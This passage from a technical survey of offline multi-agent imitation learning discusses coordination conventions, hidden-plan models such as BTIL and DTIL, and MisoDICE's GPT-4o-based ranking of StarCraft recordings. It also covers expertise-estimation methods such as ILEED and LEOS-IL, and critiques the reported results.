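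One fix is to update the agents one at a time. Once the first agent starts to favour one convention, the second can respond to that, and the pair settles on one convention. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (2024) tests this on Bridge, a grid world where one agent must step back to let the other cross. The 500 recordings mix two optimal solutions, one for each order of crossing. Only the two methods with sequential updates came close to the best possible score. When the researchers made their own method update both agents simultaneously in an XOR game, the updates conflicted and the method failed.

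These methods need rewards and keep only one convention. That is enough for a team that trains and works together, but it leaves an agent unprepared for a partner who follows the other convention.

### When watching the other agent is enough

*MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) lets simulated and real robots observe each other and adjust, which is how people usually manage to pass in a corridor. Each robot has a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a movement plan. Such a policy can represent several distinct plans without averaging them. The robot carries out the first part of its plan, observes where the other robot is, and plans again.

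In the Swap task, two agents exchange places around a central obstacle. The demonstrations are divided equally among six solutions, which differ in the side each agent takes and in who yields. The results for 100 runs were:

| Method | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Cloning with an ordinary network | 98 |
| Multi-agent adversarial imitation | 99 |
| Diffusion, other agent not observed | 52 |
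| Diffusion, other agent observed | 15 |

The ordinary network averaged "go left" and "go right" and drove straight into the obstacle. The two diffusion methods reproduced each agent's recorded paths about equally well, as measured by the researchers' distance metric, but one collided more than three times as often as the other. Matching each agent's behaviour separately is therefore a poor test of whether a team has learned to coordinate.

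Dong and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to training the agents jointly, but their joint loss is the sum of the individual losses, and each agent has its own parameters, so one agent's errors do not affect another's updates. The improvement over the 52 collisions more plausibly comes from what the agents can see.

They also had two real robot arms carry a basket around an obstacle, after training on eight demonstrations of passing it on the left and eight on the right. The arms sometimes started in opposite directions, but they converged on one side after replanning and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The basket could bend a little until they converged. In simulation, with a rigid pot, the arms succeeded in 15 of 20 trials.

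Agents can coordinate by observing each other when their first movements reveal their choices and there is still time to change them. Suppose two walkers choose sides again at random after each mismatch. The chance that they are still mismatched after k choices is 2^(−k), or about 3% after five. If both instead always switch sides after a mismatch, they stay mismatched. Dong and colleagues suggest that the randomness of diffusion helps avoid such deadlocks, but report that agents in highly symmetric settings may still choose incompatible plans and collide or stall.

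Cloning does not guarantee that agents will recover from a mismatch, because competent demonstrators were never in one. Observing the partner cannot help if both agents must commit at the same moment from a starting position that looks the same under either convention. Sometimes current positions don't reveal a partner's convention but past encounters do, as when the partner kept left with the last three people. The agent then needs a memory of those encounters.

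### A hidden variable for the plan

Another approach is to model the convention explicitly. Let z stand for the team's plan, which the recordings do not state. The joint policy becomes

π(a | s) = Σ_z p(z) × π₁(a₁ | s, z) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, z).

In the corridor, z is "left" or "right". Each agent's choice is certain once z is known, so the model reproduces both groups of teams without collisions. But all agents must use the same z. If each agent draws its own, the collision rate goes back to 2q(1 − q). A designer who controls the whole team can fix z in advance or broadcast it.

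An agent with an unfamiliar partner has to infer the partner's plan, z. By Bayes' rule, the probability of z given the partner's observed behaviour is proportional to p(z) times the probability of that behaviour under z. Suppose left-keepers drift left in the first second 80% of the time and right-keepers do so 20% of the time. If both plans are equally likely at the start, one leftward drift raises the probability of "left" to 80%, and another independent observation of the same kind raises it to 94%.

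An early use of hidden variables in multi-agent imitation dealt with roles. Le, Yue and colleagues (2017), in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, wanted to imitate the defence in professional football. The player listed first might be a left defender in one recording and a midfielder in another, so a policy for "player 1" would mix different jobs. Their method alternates between three steps:

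1. A hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of unobserved states through the observations they produce, estimates how well each player's movements fit each role. An assignment algorithm then gives every player a different role.
2. The learner trains one policy per role, running all the policies together so that each gets used to the others' mistakes.
3. The role model is refitted to the movements that the policies produce.

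They first tested the method on a game in which four predators must surround a prey. Each expert always approached from its own side, but the learner was not given these assignments. With inferred roles, the learned predators failed in 8% of games, compared with 2% for the experts. With arbitrary roles, they failed in 70%, even though the researchers had made the prey easier to catch. Both versions could query the experts for the correct action in new states, so the difference came from the roles.

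The football data covered 45 matches and about 7,500 sequences of play. Inferring roles substantially reduced the distance between players' predicted and actual positions. Le and colleagues had no reward with which to measure the quality of the learned defence, so they also inspected it visually.

### Teams whose members have different plans in mind

Assigning a different role to every player assumes that the team has divided the work sensibly. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), gives each member i a separate hidden state xᵢ, which may change during the task and conflict with a teammate's.

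In the Movers task, Alice and Rob must carry boxes to a flag, and each box takes two people to lift. Each person's hidden state is their destination. For each member, the model has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ), which gives the probability of each action for a given destination, and a transition model Tᵢ, which gives the probability of changing destination. If Alice walks to one box and Rob to another, the model can represent this as two sensible policies with mismatched destinations.

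BTIL starts with a rough guess at both parts. For every unlabelled recording, it works forwards and backwards through time to calculate how probable each combination of destinations is at each step. It then counts each action and each change of destination, weighting uncertain cases by their probability, and uses the counts to update the two parts. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. Labels showing the true destinations in some recordings link the hidden states to real places. The method is practical only for small teams, because the amount of computation per time step grows with |X|²ⁿ for |X| possible hidden states and n members. With five destinations each, this is 625 for two members and almost 10 million for five.

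Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on Movers and Cleanup. In Cleanup, two teammates carry rubbish bags individually and should avoid going for the same bag. Seo and Unhelkar define suboptimal behaviour as misaligned plans, such as heading for different boxes in Movers. By this definition, 49% of the simulated training data was suboptimal for Movers and 7% for Cleanup.

Each score is the distance between the true and learned policies, so lower is better. For Alice in Movers, with 20 labelled recordings and a known transition model, random choice scored 0.14, cloning 0.15, adversarial imitation 0.21 and BTIL 0.07. Adding 180 unlabelled recordings brought BTIL down to 0.05. Labelling all 200 recordings improved cloning to 0.06 and BTIL to 0.03, so BTIL's advantage over cloning was larger when fewer recordings were labelled.

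The researchers also recorded 33 people working with a computer-controlled partner. An interface regularly asked each person to choose a destination, and these choices served as the labels. In Movers, BTIL misidentified the person's destination 14% of the time when all the training recordings had labels and 20% when a fifth did. Guessing was wrong 72% of the time. In Cleanup, the corresponding error rates were 30%, 42% and 77%.

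None of these tests measures how fast the learned team moves the boxes. BTIL aims to reproduce how teams act, so a perfect copy of the simulated Movers teams would repeat their misunderstandings, with teammates heading for different boxes about as often as in the original teams. Such a copy is useful for a coach or a robot partner that needs to recognise these misunderstandings.

### Larger tasks and a test of performance

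*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) presents the Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), which keeps the separate hidden states but replaces BTIL's tables with neural networks. Each team member sees only part of the situation and has two policies. One selects the next subtask from the member's observation and current subtask, and the other selects an action for the selected subtask.

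DTIL also works in cycles. It first finds the most probable sequence of subtasks behind each recording, handling each team member separately so that computation grows only in proportion to team size. It then runs the current policies in a simulator and adjusts them until two occupancies match the recordings: how often each action occurs with each observation and subtask, and how often each subtask follows another. The designer must supply a finite set of subtasks. Subtask labels are optional, but without them "subtask 2" in the model may correspond to the experts' subtask 3, or to none of their subtasks.

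The tests used 50 training demonstrations per task. In Multi-Jobs, two workers divide their time between two or three workplaces, and in Flood, two rescuers help victims at four sites. The average rewards were:

| Method | Multi-Jobs, 2 places | Multi-Jobs, 3 places | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.1 | 28.7 | −99 | 4.6 |
| Cloning | 9.6 | 11.8 | −150 | 0.0 |
| Independent learners, no hidden state | 14.7 | 27.8 | −107 | 5.6 |
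| DTIL, no labels | 16.8 | 27.0 | −108 | 5.4 |
| DTIL, 20% labelled | 21.6 | 27.3 | −99 | 4.9 |

BTIL scored −150 in Movers, no better than cloning, because it learns only from the recordings and cannot train in a simulator. It still identified the members' subtasks there with about 90% accuracy, against 78% for DTIL with the same share of labels, so a method can evidently identify what a team is doing without being able to perform the task well.

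DTIL compares less favourably with independent learners, which use the same underlying imitation method without a hidden state. They earned about as much reward as unlabelled DTIL in three of the four tasks. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that the tasks were simple enough for a learner to extract one good solution and ignore the others. Both methods also won 47% of battles in each of two StarCraft II tasks with teams of five, though DTIL earned somewhat more reward. Those two tasks did not test pooling, because a single trained policy had generated the demonstrations.

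Even in the other tasks, the demonstrators were programs written or trained by the researchers. In Multi-Jobs, a worker that met the other worker picked its next workplace at random. This produces varied behaviour, but these experiments don't test the left-right problem in its pure form, where half the teams in a dataset consistently follow one convention and half follow another.

DTIL learns to perform the tasks, but its objective is to match the demonstrators. In Flood, adding labels lowered its reward from 5.4 to 4.9, closer to the demonstrators' 4.6. The differences are small, but a drop is expected, because a policy that matches the demonstrators more closely should lose any accidental advantage over them.

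A designer could try to keep the skill and remove the misunderstandings. In Movers, this would mean keeping the learned policies for reaching each box and replacing the learned choice of destination with a rule that sends both members to the same place. Neither paper tests this. The designer would also have to judge which combinations of plans are good, because the demonstrations alone do not provide that information.

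### Experts with different aims

The experts discussed so far share a goal but differ in how they reach it. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ask when it is safe to pool experts with different goals, such as the fast driver and the safe driver. Their result is for the single-agent setting, where each expert acts alone and its rewards do not depend on what the others do.

They first prove that pooling everything can fail even with unlimited data. Their example has one state, three actions and two objectives:

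| Action | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | 5/6 | 5/6 |

One expert always plays a₁ and the other always plays a₂, and both policies are Pareto-optimal. A policy cloned from their pooled data plays each action with probability ½ and earns ½ per step on both objectives. Always playing a₃ would earn 5/6 on both, so the cloned policy is not Pareto-optimal.

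Training a separate policy for each expert avoids this but wastes data, because experts with different aims still agree in many states. For example, a fast driver and a safe driver both stop at a red light. The proposed algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), finds states in which two experts took different actions. It then trains each expert's policy on that expert's data, plus everyone's data from the states where no disagreement has appeared.

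For deterministic experts, the expected loss of expert ℓ's policy on any objective is at most

C × |S_common| / (e(1 − γ)²N) + |S_different| / (e(1 − γ)²N_ℓ),

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. S_common contains the states in which all the experts would act alike and S_different contains the rest. N is the total number of recorded state-action pairs and N_ℓ is the number from expert ℓ. C measures how much more often expert ℓ visits a common state than the pooled data do, taking the worst case.

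For example, suppose ten experts each contribute the same amount of data on a task with 1,000 states and disagree in 50 of them. If they all visit the common states equally often, C is 1. The bound is then proportional to 950/10 + 50 = 145, compared with 1,000 for training each expert's policy separately, so each expert needs to supply about a seventh as much data. If expert ℓ visits a common state that none of the others reach, C rises to 10 and the advantage disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that no method that must return a separate policy for each expert from fixed datasets can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor.

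In three small simulated environments, pooling all the demonstrations never reached the set of Pareto-optimal policies, however large the dataset. Separate training reached it but needed more data than MA-BC. An extension of MA-BC to continuous drone control, which comes without a proof, pools similar actions from nearby positions. Pooling over a wider range improved results when data were scarce but worsened them when data were plentiful.

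Applying the principle here would mean treating left-keeping and right-keeping teams as two experts, pooling their behavior in an empty corridor and separating their behavior when agents meet. If one controller directs the whole team, the single-agent result can apply directly. Agents that act separately would still have to agree on which of the two learned policies to follow. The guarantee also doesn't cover what one agent could gain by deviating, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues leave the combination of several objectives and interacting agents to future work.

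## Can good and bad recordings be told apart without labels?

When an archive mixes recordings of skilled and unskilled teams, the learner cannot tell from the recordings alone which ones to copy. A clustering algorithm might separate two styles of play, but it cannot identify the better one, and copying the more common style goes wrong if most teams are unskilled. The learner therefore needs some knowledge of the task from outside the data. MisoDICE, Bui and colleagues' method for cooperative games, gets it from a language model that compares recordings in pairs. The method then ranks the recordings based on these comparisons and uses the ranking to learn a policy for each agent.

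### From comparisons to a ranking

The main tests use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights units run by the game's built-in AI. For each battle, Bui and colleagues draw 2,000 random pairs from 1,200 unlabelled recordings and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which recording in each pair shows better play. The prompt describes both sides' health, shields and deaths, the units' positions and weapon cooldowns, and what their actions mean.

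The model makes mistakes, and 2,000 pairs are less than 0.3% of all possible pairs. MisoDICE therefore fits a reward function to the answers, using an earlier algorithm by the same researchers. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, assume that the judge prefers recording σ₁ to recording σ₂ with probability

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R(σ₁)) / (exp(R(σ₁)) + exp(R(σ₂)))

where R(σ) is the sum of an unknown reward over all steps of the recording. If the sums are 12 and 10, the judge prefers the better recording 88% of the time.

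Many methods first estimate this reward and then run reinforcement learning on it. O-MAPL instead learns Q(s, a), the value of taking the joint action a in state s, together with V(s), a softened maximum of Q over the available actions. These determine the reward of each step, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], so O-MAPL can train Q directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

O-MAPL can also produce a policy, but MisoDICE uses only the rewards. It adds them up for each recording, ranks the 1,200 totals, and treats the top k recordings as expert play.

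Few of the comparisons are between a good team and a bad one. The archive contains 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings, so a random pair includes one of each with probability 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or 28%. GPT-4o has to choose between two poor recordings in 69% of pairs.

### From a ranking to a policy

The learner could simply clone the top k recordings and discard the rest. MisoDICE keeps the rest because the expert set is small and the other recordings cover more of the game. It looks for a joint policy whose occupancy ρ minimises

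KL(ρ ‖ ρᴱ) + α KL(ρ ‖ ρᵁ)

where ρᴱ is the occupancy of the selected recordings and ρᵁ that of the whole archive. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The first term pulls the learner towards the selected teams, and the second keeps it in situations that the archive covers.

This objective comes from DemoDICE, a method for a single learner that *CEIL* (2023) describes with the same two terms. DemoDICE requires somebody to supply the expert set, while MisoDICE uses its ranking to choose that set.

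In the simplified case where actions have no effect on later states, the best policy would be proportional to (ρᴱ)^(1/(1+α)) × (ρᵁ)^(α/(1+α)), so a larger α moves it closer to the overall behavior in the archive. Suppose the selected teams retreat in some situation 80% of the time, while teams across the whole archive retreat 30% of the time. The learned policy would retreat 78% of the time with α = 0.05, 57% with α = 1 and 34% with α = 10.

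A large α therefore brings back the bad play that the ranking was meant to remove. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) proposes a looser constraint for highly suboptimal data. In tests by Bui and colleagues, the average return on 2c_vs_64zg, a battle of two units against 64, was 16.4 with α = 0.05 and 10.9 with α = 10. Removing the second term gave 15.9. The difference from 16.4 is within the variation between runs, so the term contributes little at its best setting.

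Training has three stages, which match those that *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) lists for DemoDICE:

1. A discriminator c(s, a) learns to distinguish the selected recordings from the whole archive. Its output gives the ratio ρᴱ/ρᵁ = c/(1 − c). For example, c = 0.8 means that a state and action are four times as common among the selected recordings.
2. A value function ν(s) accounts for where actions lead. It enters the advantage A(s, a) = log(ρᴱ/ρᵁ) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s), and training chooses ν to minimise (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] + (1 + α)E_U[exp(A/(1 + α) − 1)], where s₀ is a starting state and E_U an average over the archive.
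3. Each recorded step receives the weight w(s, a) = exp(A(s, a)/(1 + α) − 1). Every agent i then clones its own actions by maximising Σ w(s, a) log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) over the archive.

An action gets a high weight if the selected teams take it unusually often or if it leads to states typical of those teams. The weight depends on the whole team's actions, and every member gets the same weight.

With many agents, the joint state is too large for a single value function, so MisoDICE learns a value νᵢ for each agent and combines them with a mixing network, ν = φ₀ + Σ φᵢνᵢ. The network is linear because of how ν enters the advantage A, with a plus sign for the next state and a minus sign for the current one. If the network were convex but curved, the minus sign would make the second term concave, and the exponential of A could have several local minima. With a linear network, A is linear in the local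 values, so its exponential is convex.

Convexity holds for the local values when the mixing weights are fixed, and for the mixing weights when the local values are fixed. It does not extend to the parameters of the neural networks that compute those values, so training can still end at a poor solution. Bui and colleagues cite overfitting as a second reason to avoid more complex mixing networks when data are limited.

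### StarCraft scores, with the experts' own for comparison

Bui and colleagues compare MisoDICE with other algorithms but do not list the demonstrators' own scores. The recordings come from existing datasets, and *ComaDICE* (2024), a paper on learning from recordings with rewards, gives their average returns for four of the battles. In the table, "per-agent DemoDICE" means that each agent runs DemoDICE separately on its own observations and actions.

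| Average return | 2c_vs_64zg | 5m_vs_6m | 6h_vs_8z | corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole archive | 8.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Cloning the selected recordings | 12.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Per-agent DemoDICE | 14.6 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| MisoDICE | 16.4 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Poor demonstrators | 8.9 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Expert demonstrators | 19.9 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 19.9 |

MisoDICE scores higher than the other algorithms in all four battles. On 2c_vs_64zg, it closes about two thirds of the gap between the poor demonstrators and the experts. On corridor it closes 6%, and in the other two battles it scores below the poor demonstrators.

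Win rates are lower still, because a team can earn points for damaging the enemy and then lose. MisoDICE won 13% of battles on 2c_vs_64zg and between 1% and 1.5% on each of the other three maps. The 13% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across runs, and is close to the 12% that per-agent DemoDICE won.

*MisoDICE* also reports results on 15 tasks from the second version of the benchmark, which randomises unit types and starting positions. MisoDICE's return was 0.5 to 3 points higher than the best cloning variant's. Its lead over a version of itself that adds up the local values ranged from 0 to 1.4 points, with a tie at 5.6 in one of the largest battles. MisoDICE scored below the *medium*-quality teams whose returns *ComaDICE* lists in all 15 tasks.

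These tasks do support keeping the unselected recordings. In 14 of the 15 tasks, cloning worked better with half the weight on the whole archive than with all the weight on the selected recordings. Two hundred selected recordings were apparently too few, and the poor teams' data helped make up for the shortage.

The composition of the archive seems to matter more than the algorithm. In an earlier paper by Bui and colleagues, a policy trained with O-MAPL on GPT-4o's comparisons won 79.5% of battles on 2c_vs_64zg and 94.5% on corridor. In the MisoDICE tests, the same algorithm won 3.9% and 0%. The earlier experiments drew their pairs from poor, medium and good recordings. If each level supplied a third of the recordings and the judge made no mistakes, poor teams would account for one ninth of the preferred recordings, whereas they account for five sixths of the MisoDICE archive. Plain cloning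 of the preferred recordings won 65.6% and 89.6% in the earlier experiments.

### Is the labelling or the imitation at fault?

Bui and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 selected recordings came from experts, but they repeated the StarCraft experiments with the true labels, which removes all labelling errors. MisoDICE then scored 16.1 on 2c_vs_64zg, compared with 16.4 with GPT-4o's help, and improved by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the other three maps. So most of the gap to the experts must come from the imitation stage or from the small number of good recordings.

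*ComaDICE*'s results help separate these two causes. Cloning 1,000 recordings, all good, scored 17.9 on 2c_vs_64zg and 10.8 on corridor, so more expert data would probably help there. On 5m_vs_6m it scored only 7.0, although the experts averaged 20. No method of sorting can fix that, because the data had no bad recordings to remove.

The comparison with true labels is flawed because something besides the labels evidently changed between the two sets of runs. Cloning the whole archive doesn't use labels, so its score should have stayed the same, but on 2c_vs_64zg it rose from 8.5 to 11.7.

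Two other results suggest that 8.5 is too low a baseline. In *ComaDICE*, cloning only poor recordings scored 11.6 on this map. When Bui and colleagues set k to 1,200, so that every recording counted as expert, MisoDICE scored 10.4. In that setting the selected recordings are the whole archive, so its objective reduces to cloning everything. Some of MisoDICE's apparent 7.9-point lead over the 8.5 baseline therefore does not come from telling good recordings from bad.

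The choice of k affects the results more than the description "relatively robust" in the paper suggests:

| Recordings treated as expert | 50 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on 2c_vs_64zg | 11.8 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |

In all 19 StarCraft tasks, the best value of k was 200, the number of expert recordings the researchers had included. At k = 400, at least half of the recordings treated as expert come from poor teams. Someone with a real archive would not know the right k, and could not find it by comparing the finished policies without a reward function or some other way to test them.

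A fixed k also assumes that the archive contains expert play. The ranking always has a top 200, even if every team in the archive is mediocre. The experiments also left out the medium-quality recordings in the source datasets. On 2c_vs_64zg, the expert teams averaged 19.9 and the poor ones 8.9, with standard deviations of little more than a point, so almost no recordings lay near the boundary between them. A typical archive of human play would have many borderline cases.

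### When the judge is weak or does not understand the task

Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered MisoDICE's return on 2c_vs_64zg from 16.4 to 12.2. That is slightly less than plain cloning achieved on the recordings GPT-4o selected, so on this map using the better language model helped about as much as using the better learning algorithm. On the 15 newer tasks, the drop was between 0.1 and 1.3 points. Current language models would probably label recordings better than GPT-4o, but the results with true labels leave little room for improvement on these archives.

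Bui and colleagues also tried a rule that prefers whichever recording has the higher true return. It did worse than expected for a rule that uses reward information, which imitation learning normally lacks. On 2c_vs_64zg, MisoDICE scored 15.0 with it, and cloning the selected recordings scored 9.7, compared with 12.6 for GPT-4o's selection. The researchers point out that agents may collect reward by attacking when the team would benefit from something else. That concern is reasonable in general, but in this archive the returns separate experts from poor teams almost perfectly. A likelier explanation is that O-MAPL loses information when it converts comparisons into rewards, or that the runs differ by chance.

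The researchers used only the rule in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark in which each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated robot. They did not use a language model there because a list of joint angles and velocities gives it little useful information, whereas a StarCraft state can be described in words, such as "two units left, both badly damaged". The table adds the experts' returns and the results of cloning pure expert data, both from *ComaDICE*.

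| Average return | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole archive | 123 | 1,027 | −202 |
| Cloning the selected recordings | 158 | 1,911 | −73 |
| Per-agent DemoDICE | 135 | 1,826 | −278 |
| MisoDICE | 207 | 2,026 | −72 |
| Cloning pure expert data | 210 | 2,046 | 3,251 |
| Expert demonstrators | 2,452 | 2,055 | 2,785 |

MisoDICE's results differ across the three robots. On Ant, it recovers almost all of the experts' performance from an archive in which five sixths of the recordings are poor, the best result in the paper. On Hopper, it recovers very little, but cloning pure expert data does no better, so the mixture of good and bad recordings is not the main obstacle. The HalfCheetah result is worrying because ordinary cloning of experts works well there and MisoDICE fails completely. Either the ranking picked the wrong recordings or 200 good ones were too few.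 A run with true labels would show which, but the researchers did that test only for StarCraft.

### What a blend of teams does to the theory

Bui and colleagues prove that, for any archive, if each agent separately maximises its own weighted cloning objective, the product of their policies is the best *product* policy for the whole team. But that policy may still coordinate badly, as the cloned walkers in the corridor do.

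Each agent's learned policy can also be written as a simple formula in that agent's value function, if the recorded joint behaviour is a product policy. A mix of good and bad teams generally violates this assumption, even if the members of each team act independently.

Suppose that in some state, both units of an expert team always retreat, both units of a poor team always attack, and expert teams supply a sixth of the data. Each unit then retreats with probability 1/6. If the two units' actions were independent, both would retreat with probability 1/36. In the data, both retreat with probability 1/6, because a unit retreats only when its team is expert, and then its partner retreats too.

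Perfect labels would remove the problem in this example, since attacking would get zero weight. But if 10% of the selected data for this state comes from poor teams, then with α = 0.05, and ignoring later states, each learned unit retreats with probability 0.88. The two units then act differently 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time, although no team in the archive ever did so. Labelling errors can therefore introduce combinations of actions that neither good nor poor teams would have chosen, as well as some bad play.

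The discriminator has a related blind spot. MisoDICE builds it as a linear combination of per-agent discriminators, again to keep the training objective well behaved. Suppose good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy, X or Y, and bad teams split it. If the mixing weights depend only on the state, then

c(X, X) + c(Y, Y) = c(X, Y) + c(Y, X)

whatever the individual discriminators learn. The discriminator cannot give both concentrated attacks a high score and both split attacks a low one. It can recognise good teams by what individual members do, but misses differences that lie purely in how their actions fit together. GPT-4o may have noticed such a difference when it compared the recordings, but the later stage cannot fully use it.

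### Judging single steps

The ranking accepts or rejects whole recordings, as is common. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises most existing methods for judging quality this coarsely. The criticism applies only partly to MisoDICE, because its final weights differ from step to step. An expert team's rare blunder will get a low weight if it is more typical of the poor teams. But the weights still come from labels on whole recordings, and they do not show which team member blundered.

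*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a single learner more detailed feedback. For every recorded step, a program writes a short text about how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how to correct it. A language model learns to predict these texts from the state and action. The policy then trains on expert actions, with an extra penalty whenever the language model assigns the expert's text a lower probability given the policy's action than given the expert's action.

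This approach outperformed DemoDICE and other methods on eight control tasks, including parking a car and inserting a peg. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used no clean expert set and selected data by looking for runs of positive labels. Hand-written rules about features such as the distance to an object define what counts as good. A team version would need rules for judging combinations of actions, and those are harder to write.

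Pan and colleagues try to score demonstrations with almost no outside judgement. Their method, also for a single learner, alternates between scoring the demonstrations and retraining on the scores, then refines the result through further interaction with the environment. They report that its advantage is clearest when the demonstrators have little expertise.

Their mixture equation, ρᵢ = αᵢρ⁺ + (1 − αᵢ)ρ⁻, stays true if we swap the good component ρ⁺ with the bad component ρ⁻ and replace every level of expertise αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ. Even with unlimited recordings, we could therefore learn at most that there are two kinds of behaviour and who shows more of which. To decide which kind is good, we need at least one piece of information from outside the recordings.

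## Which members of a group should be imitated?

Ranking whole recordings gives everyone in a good recording the same credit, including a weak player whose teammates were responsible for the result. To leave that player out, the learner needs an estimate of each person's skill. Skill is easiest to estimate for people who act alone, because their results don't depend on anyone else's actions.

### Estimating skill when people act alone

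ILEED, the method that Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) present in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needs to know who made each recording but not how skilled anyone is. It assumes that a demonstrator follows the optimal policy π* part of the time and otherwise picks an action at random:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

Here |A| is the number of actions and ρᵢ(s), between 0 and 1, is demonstrator i's expertise in state s. ILEED calculates ρᵢ(s) from how much each of several hidden skills matters in state s and how good demonstrator i is at each skill. It learns the policy, skills and expertise levels jointly by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions.

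Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and another takes it 60% of the time. Cloning both equally gives a policy that takes it 75% of the time. ILEED can instead fit the data with a policy that always takes the better action and expertise levels of 0.8 and 0.2, but a policy that takes it 90% of the time, with expertise levels of 1 and 0.25, fits just as well. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can disappear when different states require overlapping skills, because a change to a demonstrator's estimated expertise in one state must then also fit their behaviour in others.

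In a grid world with obstacles, where only one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 and cloning earned 0.18. The gains on human data were smaller. Six people of three skill levels guided a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of these people's data, ILEED succeeded 66% of the time and the best cloning method 62%. With data from all six people, both succeeded 78% of the time. ILEED also estimated the expertise of chess players in five rating groups from their endgames. The estimates never fell as the ratings rose, but they ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

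ILEED treats mistakes as random, so it has no way to represent a bad habit. LEOS-IL, the single-learner method of Pan and colleagues, allows for one by modelling each person's data as a mixture of a shared good component and a shared bad one. It starts with random guesses of everyone's expertise and then alternates between two steps:

1. A network gives every recorded state and action a score, the probability that it belongs to the good component. The network trains by predicting who produced each action, using the score and the current expertise estimates.
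2. Each person's new expertise estimate is the share of their actions that score above 0.5.

Guessing who took an action can reveal its quality because good actions come mostly from skilled people. If two people supply equal amounts of data and have expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the better one supplies 90% of the good actions and 10% of the bad ones. LEOS-IL starts again if everyone's estimated expertise is nearly equal. An expert then checks five of its "good" and "bad" labels, and the method swaps the two labels throughout if most of the five are wrong. In tests, checking one label worked about as well.

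In a second stage, the learner trains in a simulator, where its reward rises with the score. The scoring network also keeps training, using the learner's behaviour as examples of bad play and the highest-scoring demonstrations as examples of good play.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots with six demonstrators, whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other:

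| Average reward | Ant, wide range | Ant, low range | Walker2d, wide range | Walker2d, low range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 | 308 | 437 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 | 440 | 605 |
| LEOS-IL | 6,085 | 5,932 | 3,959 | 2,962 |
| Adversarial imitation of the good data only | 5,660 | 5,542 | 3,703 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL performs almost as well as a method given information about which data are good, and sometimes better. Cloning and ILEED had no simulator, but adversarial imitation of all the data had one and still scored only 1,387 on Ant in the wide-range test.

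The low range is harder because knowing who took an action is less help in judging whether it was good. With expertise levels of 0.15 and 0.05, the better demonstrator takes 75% of the good actions and 47% of the bad ones. After the first stage, only 43% to 79% of the actions that LEOS-IL labelled good were actually good, depending on the robot. The second stage raised this to at least 88%.

The tests suited the method in two ways. All six demonstrators drew on the same good policy and the same bad policy, as the model assumes. The researchers also set the method's estimate of the share of good data to the true value. When they raised that estimate from 10% to 20% in the low-range test, the reward on Ant fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

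### Why these estimates do not carry over to groups

Both methods rate people by their actions alone, but in a group the quality of an action depends on what the others do. *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that ILEED's assumption that randomness indicates poor play fails even in rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random is the equilibrium strategy. A player who always chose rock would be rated an expert, even though any opponent who noticed the pattern could win.

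Results can correct such mistakes, and in a two-player competitive game each player has their own result. STRIL, the method of Lei and colleagues, uses these results to select recordings without knowing who played. It learns a short numerical description of the player's strategy in each recording. It uses the 5% of recordings that come with results to estimate how badly players with similar strategies lose when they lose, and clones only the recordings with the lowest estimates.

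Lei and colleagues scored each learned player by its average result against the demonstrator it did worst against. In Pong, where −1 means losing every game, cloning every demonstrator scored −0.83 and STRIL scored −0.34. In Limit Texas Hold'em, cloning every demonstrator lost 1.26 chips per game and STRIL won 0.66. A version of STRIL that doesn't use game results, and instead discards the most random players, also improved on plain cloning, even though it relies on the assumption that fails in rock-paper-scissors. In all three games tested, it did worse than the version that uses results.

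A cooperative group may receive only one score for all its members, so the learner also has to solve the credit assignment problem.

### Swapping one member for another

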